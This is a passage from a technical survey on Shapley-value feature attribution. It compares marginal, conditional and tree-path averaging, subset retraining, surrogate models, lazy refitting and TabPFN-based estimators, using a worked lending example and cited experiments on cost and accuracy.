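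Marginal averaging keeps the dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity properties of Baseline Shapley, because averaging preserves them. Whether it satisfies symmetry is disputed. Take f = x1 + x2, where each feature is 1 or 2, and let x1 be 2 with probability p and x2 be 2 with probability q. At (2,2) the scores are 1 − p and 1 − q, which differ when p ≠ q even though the model treats the features alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that the rarer value should get more credit, because it lies further from its average and so does more to make the output unusual. That seems right if the scores are meant to explain a departure from the average.

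### Setting an input is an intervention

Lundberg and Lee offered marginal averaging only as an approximation to the conditional average. Janzing and colleagues argue that the conditional average was the wrong definition and that marginal averaging is correct in its own right.

Their argument begins by separating an applicant's real income from the income entered into the program. The two numbers are normally equal, but only the entered one causes the program's output. To measure the effect of a cause, we have to set it ourselves and leave everything else alone. Typing "high income" into the program tells us nothing about whether the applicant owns a home, so the home ownership entry should keep its usual distribution. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone has set and Y is the program's output,

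E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄)]

The right-hand side is marginal averaging. The conditional average, E[Y | X_S = x_S], describes cases where someone has merely observed the values in S, and these values carry information about the missing features.

In the lending example, applicants with a high income average 9.2 points. If we set income to high for everyone, the average is 8. The difference of 1.2 points arises because 80% of high earners own a home, compared with 50% of the population, and a home is worth four points to a high earner. The conditional average includes those points in the value of income alone, even though the program awards them for owning a home.

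The argument doesn't depend on how income and home ownership affect each other in the world, so an applicant can't use it to predict what would happen if she got a raise, which might lead her to buy a home. Janzing and colleagues restrict their causal claim to the program's inputs and output.

They also tested the two kinds of averaging on linear models, where they took the correct score for feature i to be wi(xi − E[Xi]), its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. They ran 1,000 trials on simulated data with three features, then a similar experiment with ten. They ran another 1,000 trials on smartphone motion records, using a model that predicted one randomly chosen measurement from three others. The marginal scores came closer to the values given by the formula.

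This adds little to the causal argument. On a linear model, marginal averaging gives exactly that formula, apart from sampling error, because adding feature i to any subset only replaces its average value with its actual one. Anyone who prefers conditional averaging would reject the formula as the standard of correctness.

The causal argument is persuasive if the question is what each input does to the output, but some researchers also want explanations to reflect the data. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, accept that baselines and marginal averaging are the easiest to use, since they query the model directly, but object that both put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the statistical relationships among the features. Breaking those relationships can also produce inputs unlike any in the training data.

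### When filling in the mean is enough

Averaging over a background sample takes many model calls, so it is tempting to replace each missing feature with its mean and run the model once. Lundberg and Lee set out the two assumptions that make this equal to conditional averaging:

E[f(X) | x_S] = E[f(x_S, X_S̄) | x_S]

= E[f(x_S, X_S̄)], if the features are independent

= f(x_S, E[X_S̄]), if the model is linear

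If the missing features are independent of the known ones, the known features carry no information about them, so the average over the missing features no longer has to be conditioned on the known ones. If the model is linear, its average output equals its output at the average input, so the missing features can be set to their averages. The Shapley value uses every subset of features, so the first step is always valid only if all the features are independent of one another.

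If the features are independent, marginal and conditional averaging give the same scores for any model. If the model is linear, marginal averaging and filling in the mean both give the score wi(xi − E[Xi]), even when the features are strongly correlated. The lending example satisfies neither assumption, so income gets 3.3 points from conditional averaging, 4.2 from marginal averaging and 4.5 from filling in the mean.

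### What software does by default

Many users leave these choices to a software package. SHAP, the package that implements Lundberg and Lee's methods, uses marginal averaging in its KernelSHAP explainer. According to the documentation, the explainer simulates a missing feature by substituting the feature's values from a background dataset.

SHAP has a faster algorithm for models built from decision trees, called TreeSHAP, whose behaviour depends on whether the user supplies a reference dataset. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes that the algorithm uses marginal averaging by default when given one. In an older edition of the SHAP documentation, the default without a dataset is "tree_path_dependent", which uses counts of the training cases that went down each branch. The current documentation lists the default setting as "auto" and the default dataset as none. In shapiq, another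 Python package, the tree explainer uses the path-dependent mode unless the user asks for the interventional one. Two analysts can therefore report different TreeSHAP scores for the same applicant and model because only one of them supplied a dataset.

ModelOriented suggests a background of 50 to 500 rows for its R package kernelshap. The package also accepts a single row where a natural "off" value exists, as with images of handwritten digits. Since August 2024, users have been able to omit the background. According to the release notes, if there are at least 50 rows to explain, the package uses a random 200 of them as the background, or all of them if there are fewer than 200.

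That default is convenient, but it makes the explanation depend on which cases the user passes in. A lender that passes in only its rejected applicants will get scores that compare them with each other. If they all have the same low income, income will score zero for all of them, even if it's the reason they were rejected.

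## Averaging over what the known features make likely

A background sample gives a home owner of unknown income the incomes of the whole population, half of which are low. Among home owners, only one in five has a low income. Conditional averaging takes this into account by filling in missing values as often as they occur among cases that share the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Here X is a random case from the population, and x_S contains the values of the features in S for the input being explained. For our home owner, this gives 0.8·10 + 0.2·0 = 8, whereas marginal averaging gives 5.

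Lundberg and Lee originally defined v this way, and the most common argument for it is that it keeps the model's inputs realistic. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that uses body mass index. If we know a patient's weight, conditional averaging uses only index values that are plausible for that weight, while marginal averaging also includes values that nobody of that weight could have. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, illustrate the problem with handwritten digits, where filling in one digit's missing pixels from other digits produces images unlike any real digit.

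Conditional averaging also gives the same scores to any two models that agree on all real cases. Suppose that half the population had a high income and a home, and the other half had neither. The formulas 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2 and 10·x2 would then agree on every real applicant's points. Conditional averaging gives income and home ownership 2.5 points each under both formulas. Marginal averaging gives them 4 and 1 under the first formula but 0 and 5 under the second, because it also runs the formulas on high earners without homes and low earners with homes, who don't exist in this population. Frye and colleagues worry that a developer could exploit this difference by rewriting a model to hide its dependence on a sensitive attribute. Critics of conditional averaging object that it gives income credit in the second formula, which doesn't contain income.

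### The consistency result

Covert and colleagues have a more formal argument. If f estimates an average outcome, we can treat v(S) as the same kind of estimate made with less information. The estimate for all applicants should then equal the estimates for home owners and for everyone else, averaged by the sizes of the two groups. In the lending example the groups are equally large:

| | Owns a home | No home | Average of the two | v(∅) |
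| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional averaging | 8 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Marginal averaging | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4.6 |

Marginal averaging fails this test. Covert and colleagues call a value function consistent with a data distribution q if its estimates obey two rules of probability: the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, and P(A | B) = P(A, B) / P(B). Suppose f(x) is the probability of an outcome y given all the features. Then

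q(y | x_S) = Σ q(y, x_S̄ | x_S)

= Σ q(y | x_S, x_S̄) · q(x_S̄ | x_S)

= Σ f(x_S, x_S̄) · q(x_S̄ | x_S)

where each sum runs over the possible values of the missing features. The first line adds up mutually exclusive events, the second applies the definition of conditional probability, and the third substitutes f. The result is the conditional average. None of the steps involves a choice, so this is the only way to extend f to subsets of features that is consistent with q. Covert and colleagues also show that removing features in stages gives the same answer as removing them all at once, and they prove a similar result for models that estimate an average instead of a probability.

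The theorem holds for any q, so the analyst still has to choose the real population. Drawing each missing feature separately from its own column is consistent with an imaginary population in which income and home ownership are unrelated. Using a single baseline is consistent with a population made up entirely of copies of that baseline.

Using the real population also connects the scores to information theory. For an ideal classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss, knowing the features in S reduces the average loss by the mutual information between those features and the outcome, a standard measure of how much one reveals about the other.

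How convincing the result is depends on whether v(S) should be a forecast. Janzing and colleagues see the model as a program whose inputs we can set to anything, and on that view the values don't need to obey the laws of probability for real applicants. Covert and colleagues accept that other removal methods may be better for finding out how the model calculates its output. The theorem is therefore a strong reason to use conditional averaging if you want to know what the features reveal, but it doesn't establish that this is the right goal.

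### Why ideal retraining gives the same values

The ideal refits also gave 8 points to a home owner of unknown income. In fact the two methods agree on every subset, as long as the original model is ideal too. An ideal model predicts f(x) = E[Y | X = x], and an ideal refit on the features in S predicts E[Y | X_S = x_S]. By the law of iterated expectations, we can find the average outcome for a group by averaging within smaller groups first and then averaging the results:

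f_S(x_S) = E[Y | X_S = x_S]

= E[ E[Y | X] | X_S = x_S ]

= E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

In the lending example, conditional averaging therefore gives the same values as the ideal refits (4.6, 9.2, 8 and 10), and the Shapley values are again 3.3 for income and 2.1 for home ownership.

If the deployed model isn't ideal, subtracting the two definitions gives the size of the disagreement:

E[Y | X_S = x_S] − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[Y − f(X) | X_S = x_S]

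The gap between refitting on the labels and regression on the outputs is the deployed model's average error among cases that share the known features. In the earlier example, the lender's faulty model gives 6 points to high earners without homes, whose labels average 10. Its average error is 0.4 over the whole population, 0.8 among high earners and zero among home owners, which accounts for the earlier differences between the two methods. A similar gap would appear if a recession made applicants riskier after the lender had trained its model. New refits would reflect the recession, but the conditional averages would still describe the old model's outputs.

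The equality can also fail when data is limited, because the refits then contain errors. The proof assumes a training penalty that leads models to predict averages or probabilities, as squared error and cross-entropy do. Absolute error leads them to predict medians, so the equality can fail there too. If every label in the lending example matched f exactly, a refit with absolute error would give a home owner of unknown income 10 points instead of 8.

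Frye and colleagues checked the equality on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to predict whether people had taken LSD from ten yes/no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They then fitted a separate forest to each of the 1,024 subsets of features and computed Shapley values for accuracy. The results agreed with the conditional scores for the original forest, which was right about 82% of the time, so the two methods can agree closely even when the model is imperfect. But the scores were averaged over many people, which can cancel out individual errors, so the agreement could be worse for a single person.

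### Drawing plausible values for the missing features

A conditional average is easy to estimate with two yes/no features. We find all the home owners in the data and average the model's outputs for them. Frye and colleagues could also do this with their ten yes/no features.

Averaging over the people who match on the known features stops working when features take many values. Chen and colleagues point out that if we condition on a height of 5.879 feet, the only matching person may be the one whose prediction we are explaining. If this happens for every feature, v(S) equals f(x) for every subset except the empty one. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, so the Shapley values are equal for all the features, including any that are pure noise. We could accept heights within 0.025 feet instead, but then we have to decide what counts as similar, and close matches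 are still rare when we condition on many features.

Another option is to assume a shape for the data. Chen and colleagues cite work by Aas and co-authors that uses Gaussian (normal) distributions. This takes three steps:

1. Estimate the features' means μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how they vary together.
2. Compute the distribution of the missing features given the known ones. It is also Gaussian, with mean μ_S̄ + Σ_S̄S Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S) and covariance Σ_S̄S̄ − Σ_S̄S Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SS̄.
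3. Draw many sets of missing values from that distribution, run the model on each and average the outputs.

For example, suppose income and savings have a correlation of 0.6. If an applicant's income is one standard deviation above average, we draw her savings from a distribution centred 0.6 standard deviations above average, with a standard deviation 0.8 times the population's.

Real incomes are too skewed to be Gaussian. The copula version handles this by converting each feature's values to a normal scale by rank, drawing new values on that scale and converting them back. It still assumes that the relationships between features are Gaussian, so both versions can be badly biased if the data have a different structure.

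Generative models learn the structure from the data. Frye and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which an encoder compresses each case into a short code z and a decoder reconstructs the case from the code. They added a masked encoder, which sees only the known features and learns to produce similar codes to the full encoder. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − KL( q(z | x) ‖ r(z | x_S) )

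where p is the decoder, q is the full encoder and r is the masked encoder. The first term rewards accurate reconstructions, and KL measures how far apart the two encoders' distributions are. (They also added a penalty that keeps the codes close to a simple distribution.) To fill in a missing income, we give the masked encoder the known features, draw a code and decode it.

The autoencoder learns only about the data, so researchers can reuse it for any model trained on the same features. But it has to learn a different distribution for every subset of features, and it's hard to check whether all of these distributions are right.

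### Learning the average directly

We can estimate the average v(S) by regression, without knowing the full distribution of the missing features. We run the deployed model on every row, delete the columns outside S and fit a new model to those outputs rather than to the labels. This requires a separate regression for each subset.

A surrogate model replaces all these regressions with one network g, which accepts any subset of features. The training objective is

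minimise E_X E_S [ (f(X) − g(X_S, S))² ]

Each training step takes a row of data, computes f from all its features, hides a random set of them and adjusts g to predict f from the rest. The list of hidden features is called a mask. Frye and colleagues replaced hidden values with −1, which never appeared in their data. Covert and colleagues suggest giving g the mask as an extra input, so that it can distinguish a missing income from an income of zero.

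In the lending example, hiding income gives the surrogate the same input for every home owner, so it learns to predict their average of 8.

In principle, any distribution of masks works if every subset can appear, but the choice matters when training is limited. If we keep each of 100 features with probability one half, about 96% of the subsets will contain between 40 and 60 features. The Shapley formula gives every subset size the same total weight, so the surrogate would get almost no training on many of the subsets that determine the scores. Covert and colleagues therefore first choose the subset size at random, then which features to keep.

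*Conditional expectation network for SHAP (2023)* also trains one network to estimate the conditional average for any subset of a table's columns. The paper uses this network to compare a large model with smaller ones without fitting the smaller ones separately. It also uses the network to correct partial dependence plots, which show how a model's output changes with one feature but don't account for how that feature is related to the others.

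A developer who hasn't trained the model yet can avoid needing a surrogate by hiding random features during the original training. The objective is almost the same, except that the target is now the label:

minimise E_{X,Y} E_S [ ℓ(F(X_S), Y) ]

Here F is the model itself and ℓ is the training penalty. With squared error, the best possible F predicts E[Y | X_S = x_S] for every subset, as all the ideal refits would. By the proof above, it therefore gives the conditional averages of its own full-input predictions. This partly answers the objection that a refitted model is a different model, because the lender would deploy the same network that supplies v({1}) and v({2}). However, a real network won't be perfect, so its prediction for home owners may differ from the average of its predictions for individual home owners. The method also can't explain a model already trained in the ordinary way.

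### Why the masks must be random

Both objectives require masks that are independent of the input. Suppose we hid income only when it was low. Every home owner with a hidden income would then have a target of 0, and the surrogate would learn to predict 0 instead of 8. In general, when M is the random set of features left visible, the best surrogate prediction is

g(x_S, S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S, M = S]

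If M is independent of X, the second condition carries no information and we can drop it. The surrogate's objective then separates into one squared-error problem for each subset, and the conditional average solves each one.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise, using an earlier method called L2X. L2X trains two networks together. A selector receives the whole input and chooses which features to reveal, and a predictor predicts the label from those features. On images of handwritten digits, the predictor was right 96.0% of the time when given a single pixel.

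One pixel can't contain that much information about a digit. But the selector received the entire image, so it could choose a different pixel position for each digit, and the predictor could learn which position went with which digit. When Jethani and colleagues gave the same pixels to a predictor trained on random masks, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing.

They fixed the problem by training the predictor on masks that keep each pixel with probability one half, regardless of the image. The selector still looks at the image to choose pixels, but the predictor never trains on the selector's choices. This method, called REAL-X, reached 93.8% accuracy with its own predictor and 86.7% with the independent one. It needed more than one pixel to reach this accuracy, as you would expect if the pixels themselves carried the information.

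### Recent estimators

*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) compares many of these estimators with new ones based on TabPFN, the pretrained network that Rundel and colleagues used for exact retraining. Unlike Rundel and colleagues, Olsen and Christensen have TabPFN predict the deployed model's outputs instead of the labels, so they can explain any model. An earlier comparison found that separate regressions for each subset were usually the most accurate, but training a large neural network for every subset took too long. TabPFN avoids most of this problem because it needs no further training.

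Olsen and Christensen tested the estimators on simulated data with eight features, where they could calculate the true Shapley values. The Gaussian methods did best, but the data were also Gaussian. When the data came from another distribution, those methods became notably less accurate. TabPFN was the most accurate in most of their experiments, and only slightly less accurate than tree-based regressions when the deployed model's output changed in jumps.

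They also tried using TabPFN as a single surrogate, with examples of every subset in one table. They limited the table to 50,000 rows, and eight features have 254 subsets that need estimating, so each subset got fewer than 200 rows. Twenty features would have over a million subsets, and most would get no rows.

Enouen and Liu skip estimating v and train a model that produces the Shapley values in one pass. Their model is additive: it sums separate functions of the individual features, and training randomly leaves out some of these terms. They show that Shapley values can't distinguish features that work together from features that carry the same information. They recommend checking whether an additive model can match the original's accuracy before trusting its Shapley values, and they found a large accuracy gap on a bird-recognition task.

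On real data, nobody knows the true conditional averages, so it's hard to tell how good an estimate is. Frye and colleagues measure how well the estimated v(S) predicts f(x) on new cases, since the true conditional average would have the lowest squared error. This can show which of two estimators is better, but even a perfect one has some error. In the lending example, the correct value of 8 for a home owner of unknown income has an average squared error of 0.8·2² + 0.2·8² = 16.

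### Tree-path averaging

TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode is a faster way to approximate conditional averages for decision trees. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the explained input. At a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights their outputs by the share of training cases that went each way.

These shares depend on the splits higher up the tree but not on any known features that the tree tests lower down. Suppose the lender's tree splits on income first and then splits the high earners on home ownership. If income is missing, TreeSHAP gives each side of the first split a weight of one half, even when the applicant is known to own a home. The value is 0.5·10 + 0.5·0 = 5, the same as for marginal averaging. But if home ownership is missing for a high earner, the weights come from high earners only, and the value is 9.2, the same as for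 conditional averaging.

Another tree could compute exactly the same function by splitting on home ownership first and income second. The value for a home owner is then 8, but the value for a high earner falls to 8 as well. Both trees give v(∅) = 4.6, yet their Shapley values are quite different:

| Method | Income | Home ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional averaging | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| Marginal averaging | 4.2 | 1.2 |
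| Tree paths, income first | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Tree paths, home ownership first | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The learning algorithm would normally choose the tree that starts with income, because income is the better predictor. That tree's scores are closer to the marginal ones, but they give even more credit to income. Frye and colleagues found a similar pattern in their drug-use data, where TreeSHAP roughly followed the marginal scores but gave a higher score to the most predictive feature. They also attribute this to trees' tendency to split on predictive features first.

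Chen and colleagues still list the path-dependent mode among the conditional methods. Covert and colleagues describe it as a rough approximation to the conditional distribution, but they also classify it as not consistent with any data distribution. An analyst who wants conditional scores for a tree model would do better to fit a surrogate or separate regressions to the model's outputs.

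## What retraining costs and how closely cheaper methods match it

Separate regressions share a drawback with refits on the labels: every subset of features needs its own fit. There are 2^d subsets of d features, so each extra feature doubles the work. (Two of them are free, since the original model covers the full set and the empty set only needs an average.) If one fit takes a minute, the totals are:

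| Features | Subsets | Time at one minute per fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 hours |
| 14 | 16,384 | 11 days |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2 years |
| 37 | 137 billion | 261,000 years |

The last row has as many features as Williamson and Feng's hospital study. Averaging five seeds per subset, as they did for their neural networks, would multiply all these times by five. The fits are independent, so a lender with 100 machines could finish them for 20 features in about a week. With seven more features, the same machines would need more than two years.

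The lender can reuse the refits for every applicant. Marginal averaging needs no refits, but it runs the model again for each applicant, up to 2^d times the number of background rows. With ten features and 100 rows, that is up to 102,400 model calls per applicant.

To see which is cheaper, let F be the time for one fit, t the time for one prediction, K the number of background rows and n the number of applicants to explain. The total times are

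Retraining: 2^d · (F + n·t)

Marginal averaging: 2^d · n·K·t

and they are equal when n = F / [(K − 1)·t]. The number of features cancels out. If a fit takes a minute, the model makes 100,000 predictions a second and the background has 100 rows, the lender would have to explain about 60,600 applicants before retraining became cheaper. A large bank might explain that many, but only if it could afford the fits in the first place.

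### Skipping most of the subsets

Williamson and Feng could study 37 features because they fitted models for only a sample of the subsets. It is easiest to see what this does to the scores if we sample orders of the features instead. We draw m random orders, fit the models that each order passes through and average each feature's contributions. The standard error of the average is

σ / √m

where σ is the standard deviation of the feature's contribution from one order to another. In the lending example with ideal refits, home ownership adds 3.4 points if it comes first and 0.8 if it comes second, so σ is 1.3.

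Two features have only two orders, so there is no need to sample. But suppose a lender had 20 features whose contributions varied by a similar amount. Sampling 100 orders would give a standard error of 0.13. Each order passes through 19 subsets that need a fit, so this would take at most 1,900 fits, or about 32 hours instead of two years. Cutting the error to 0.013 would take 10,000 orders and up to 190,000 fits, which is more than four months.

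This error adds to the noise from seeds and tuning. It is also shared between applicants, because the lender would reuse the same fitted models for all of them. If the sampled orders happen to overstate income's contribution, they will probably do so for many applicants.

Methods that keep the original model can also save time by using algorithms built for that type of model. Chen and colleagues describe 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values and note that the model-specific ones are much faster than those that work for any model. TreeSHAP, for example, uses the structure of a single set of trees. Retraining can't use this shortcut because it has a different model for every subset.

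Leave-one-out needs only d extra fits, one per feature, so 20 features take 20 minutes at one minute per fit. It has no sampling error, but its scores differ from the Shapley values if the features overlap, and more computation won't reduce the difference.

### Starting from the model we already have

We can also reduce the computation each fit takes. The full model has already learned most of what a model without income must learn, so starting again from random weights seems wasteful.

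Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, replace each refit with one linear regression. They first set the removed feature to its mean in every row and run the full network on the result. Its predictions will be off, because its weights still expect the missing feature to vary. They then look for the change in the weights, ω, that best corrects those errors:

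minimise (1/n) Σ [yᵢ − f(x̃ᵢ) − ω·∇f(x̃ᵢ)]² + λ‖ω‖²

Here x̃ᵢ is row i with the feature set to its mean, and ∇f is how fast the output changes with each weight. The last term, a ridge penalty, keeps the change in the weights small. The method is called "lazy" because it treats the network as linear in its weights near their current values. If a model is linear in its weights, the regression without the penalty gives exactly the same result as retraining.

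Sun and Raskutti (2024), in *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, also begin with the full model and the mean-filled data, but they continue training. They hold back some rows and stop when the predictions for those rows no longer improve. The method works for boosted trees as well as neural networks.

A small example shows what kind of error these shortcuts make. Suppose an outcome is 1.5·x1 + 1.2·x2 plus noise, where each feature has mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If we remove x1, the best refit multiplies x2 by 2.4, because x2 now also has to stand in for x1 (1.2 + 0.8·1.5 = 2.4). Dropping x1 then raises the squared error by 1.5²·(1 − 0.8²) = 0.81. If we use some other coefficient c for x2, the error rises by a further (2.4 − c)². Starting from the full model and taking gradient steps of size one half, we get:

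| Model without x1 | Coefficient of x2 | Estimated importance of x1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean filling, no training | 1.2 | 2.25 |
| One step | 1.8 | 1.17 |
| Two steps | 2.1 | 0.90 |
| Three steps | 2.25 | 0.83 |
| Full refit | 2.4 | 0.81 |

An unfinished refit can't predict better than the ideal one on average, so stopping too soon overstates a feature's importance. The lazy method's penalty has the same effect. With λ = 0.1, the method would give 0.82 here.

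In this example, mean filling gives 2.25, nearly three times the refit value. That is an error only if we want to match a refit, because 2.25 is the squared coefficient of x1, the quantity Verdinelli and Wasserman's modified LOCO is designed to recover. Gao and colleagues say mean filling is better suited to measuring how much a feature affects a model than how much information it carries about the outcome.

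### How good the cheap refits are

Gao and colleagues tested the lazy method on 100 simulated datasets, each with 1,000 cases, four features and a yes/no outcome. The lazy method took 0.6 seconds on average, compared with 7.5 seconds for retraining. Both methods' 95% confidence intervals contained the true importance about 95% of the time.

They also used ten measures of ocean temperature to predict winter rainfall in the southwestern United States. Several of the measures describe El Niño and are almost interchangeable. Mean filling made two of these look far more important than retraining did, while the lazy estimates stayed close to the retrained ones.

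The lazy method saved less time in other tests. In one that removed growing shares of 220 ocean temperatures, it took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2. In a preliminary experiment with Shapley values, it was roughly five times faster than retraining and gave similar scores.

The lazy method also slows down on larger datasets. Sun and Raskutti tested it on 5,000 cases with 100 features and found it about as precise as their own method but much slower, because it uses cross-validation to choose the penalty. Their method was faster than retraining and more accurate than mean filling. It also stayed accurate as the correlation between two features increased, while mean filling did worst when the correlation was high.

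The theory behind the confidence intervals has a weakness. Gao and colleagues prove that the error in an importance score consists of a normally distributed part, which shrinks like 1/√n, and a remainder that shrinks at least that fast. A confidence interval accounts only for the normal part, so the remainder must shrink faster than 1/√n for the interval to be valid. Otherwise the remainder could be as large as the normal part, however much data we have. Sun and Raskutti state their result for neural networks in the same way.

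Singh, Pennella and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification*, prove the faster rate with fewer assumptions. They also replace the linear regression with a penalised logistic regression, which suits yes/no outcomes such as whether a borrower repays. This gives the lazy method a sounder basis for classification, although the earlier intervals seem to have worked well enough in simulations.

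These results are encouraging, but nearly all of them concern accuracy averaged over a dataset. An applicant's score depends on a few individual predictions, where errors don't average out. The networks were also small enough to retrain in seconds, so we know less about models that take long to retrain, where a shortcut would matter most.

Faster refits also don't reduce the number of subsets. If each fit were five times faster, fitting the model on every subset of 20 features would still take almost five months. With a sample of 100 feature orders, the same speedup would cut the time from 32 hours to about six.

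### The census experiment

With few enough features, we can train a separate model on every subset of them and use the results to judge methods that avoid retraining. Covert and colleagues did this in 2020 with census data, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The data had 12 features, so they needed 4,096 models. They explained predictions for 256 people, using six ways of removing features and five ways of turning the results into scores, and measured how far each explanation was from the one based on separately trained models.

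The surrogate model came closest to retraining on average. Marginal averaging and drawing each missing feature separately from its own column were sometimes competitive with it. These two methods gave nearly identical scores, which suggests that the features weren't strongly related or that the model made little use of their relationships. Default values (the mean, or the most common category) and uniform draws from each feature's range were usually far off.

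However, the surrogate occasionally made large errors, and did so more often than the other methods. A lender that checked only the average error would conclude that its surrogate was the best method available, but a few applicants would still get badly wrong explanations. An easy precaution is to refit the model on a handful of feature subsets for some applicants and compare the results with the surrogate's.

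The experiment was a fair test of how well each method imitates retraining, on one dataset. It can't show that marginal averaging described the model incorrectly, because marginal averaging isn't meant to imitate retraining. At the time, fitting thousands of models was also the only way to get the retraining results used for comparison.

### Refits without training

That changed for small tables with TabPFN, where a refit is just another run of the pretrained network with some columns deleted.

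Rundel and colleagues worked out when this is cheaper than substitution. TabPFN compares every training row with the other training rows, and every row it has to predict with all the training rows. With r training rows and n applicants, one run therefore takes about r² + r·n comparisons. For all subsets of d features, the totals are

Retraining: 2^d · (r² + r·n)

Marginal averaging: r² + 2^d · r·n·K

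If we ignore the lone r² term, these are equal when n = r / (K − 1). With 1,000 training rows and 100 background rows, retraining starts to take less compute at about ten applicants, compared with 60,600 for the conventional model. The threshold is lower because a TabPFN "fit" takes only about as much compute as predicting another 1,000 rows.

Rundel and colleagues tested this on three datasets with six features each, comparing estimates with exactly computed Shapley values. For the same amount of computing, retraining almost always had the smaller error. The main exception was one dataset with very little computing. Retraining also settled at a lower error as computing increased, but they treat substitution as an approximation to retraining. Substitution estimates a different quantity, so it was bound to do badly by that standard.

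### Times on real data

Olsen and Christensen ran TabPFN on larger problems, using five public datasets from an earlier comparison of Shapley estimators and the models explained in that comparison. They ran TabPFN separately for every subset to estimate conditional averages. Replacing the models' outputs with the labels in the table would take the same time, so the timings apply to retraining too.

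The comparison uses the error measure from Frye and colleagues, which is the average squared gap between the estimated v(S) and f(x) over the test cases and all subsets except the empty and full ones. This measure favours conditional averaging by design. For a home owner of unknown income, the average squared error is 25 for the marginal value of 5 and 16 for the conditional value, even though we calculated both values exactly.

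The table shows TabPFN's best result for each dataset, averaging eight runs of the network per subset, beside the strongest competitor:

| Dataset | Features | TabPFN: error and time | Competitor: error and time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abalone, numerical features | 7 | 1.135, 2 minutes | 1.169, 2 minutes |
| Abalone, all features | 8 | 1.142, 4 minutes | 1.180, 12 hours |
| Diabetes | 10 | 0.125, 12 minutes | 0.126, 2 seconds |
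| Wine | 11 | 0.129, 29 minutes | 0.071, 9 hours |
| Adult (census income) | 14 | 0.029, 3 days | slightly lower, 35 days |

The Adult result is the most striking because 14 features have 16,384 subsets, but Olsen and Christensen warn against drawing strong conclusions from the times. TabPFN ran on a GPU, while the older figures are for a single CPU core. The regressions can also run in parallel, so 35 days on one core might become a little over a day on 32 cores.

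The competitors in the table aren't always the ones an analyst would choose in practice. On the full abalone data, the 12-hour method was a variational autoencoder. A regression of the same type as the model being explained took under four minutes and was almost as good, with an error of 1.185. On the diabetes data, where the model was linear, ordinary linear regressions practically matched TabPFN in two seconds. When the model being explained is simple, simple regressions can provide much of the speed that people credit to foundation models.

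Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse on the wine and Adult data, where the models were tree-based. That seems fair for Adult but seems to understate the gap for wine, where TabPFN's error was about 80% higher than that of separate random forests. An analyst explaining a random forest should probably still use random forests for the regressions.

Using one run per subset instead of eight cut TabPFN's time on Adult from three days to about 11 hours, or 2.4 seconds per subset. The error stayed the same to three decimal places.

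### Marking columns as missing

TabPFN accepts tables with missing entries, but giving it the full table once and marking the unknown features as missing for each applicant worked badly. On the diabetes data, the error was at least 0.40, compared with 0.125 for deleting the columns and 0.196 for marginal averaging. Olsen and Christensen think the synthetic tables used to train TabPFN contained too few cases where a whole column was missing.

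The single surrogate, which had examples of every subset in one table, did better, but with Adult's 14 features the table held only about three rows per subset. It was slightly less accurate than separate runs and took 38 hours instead of 11, because the network had to process a much longer table each time. With conventional models, a single surrogate avoids thousands of slow fits, but with TabPFN the separate fits were faster.

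Table size is less of a restriction than it was for Rundel and colleagues. Version 2.5 accepts 50,000 training rows, and an enterprise version accepts a million. But longer tables slow every run, and version 2.5 is free only for non-commercial use, so a lender would need a licence or the older version 2.

### Predicting the scores themselves

Some researchers now want to avoid using feature subsets entirely. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds Shapley values into the network, so its model produces a prediction and its attributions together.

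Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *ExplainerPFN*, estimate scores without running the explained model at all. They generate artificial datasets, train a small network on each one and compute its Shapley values. They then train a version of TabPFN to predict those values from the network's inputs and outputs alone. This might help an outsider who has a table of a lender's past decisions but no access to the lender's model. So far, the method is only about as accurate as a surrogate trained on two to ten real explanations.

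Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that a table of decisions doesn't determine the scores, since different models can produce the same outputs. In one population, the formulas 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2 and 10·x2 agreed on every real applicant but had different marginal scores, and an outsider couldn't tell from the decisions which scores to report. The two formulas had the same conditional scores, so an outsider could in principle recover those from the decisions.

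### Where cost still decides

Computing time is no longer a good reason to reject retraining for tables with up to about 15 features and 50,000 rows. An analyst with one GPU can retrain on every subset of features in hours, and ordinary regressions may be faster still. Leave-one-out retraining is quick even for much wider tables, since 100 features would take four minutes at 2.4 seconds a run.

Each added feature still doubles the number of subsets. At the same speed, all subsets of 20 features would take about a month, and all subsets of 30 would take 80 years. Beyond about 20 features, analysts have to sample subsets whichever way they remove features. Substitution then has an advantage because extra samples require only more predictions.

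For images and text, a surrogate or a set of reference values is still usually the only realistic choice, because there are thousands of features and a single training run can be expensive. Warm starts may reduce the cost of retraining, but nobody in these studies tried them on a large model.

Using TabPFN for the refits also changes what they measure. A hospital that wants to know how much information a blood test adds can use any accurate model. But a lender that wants to know how its own boosted trees would perform without income has to refit boosted trees, and each refit takes as much compute as conventional retraining.

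## Whether an unused feature can deserve credit

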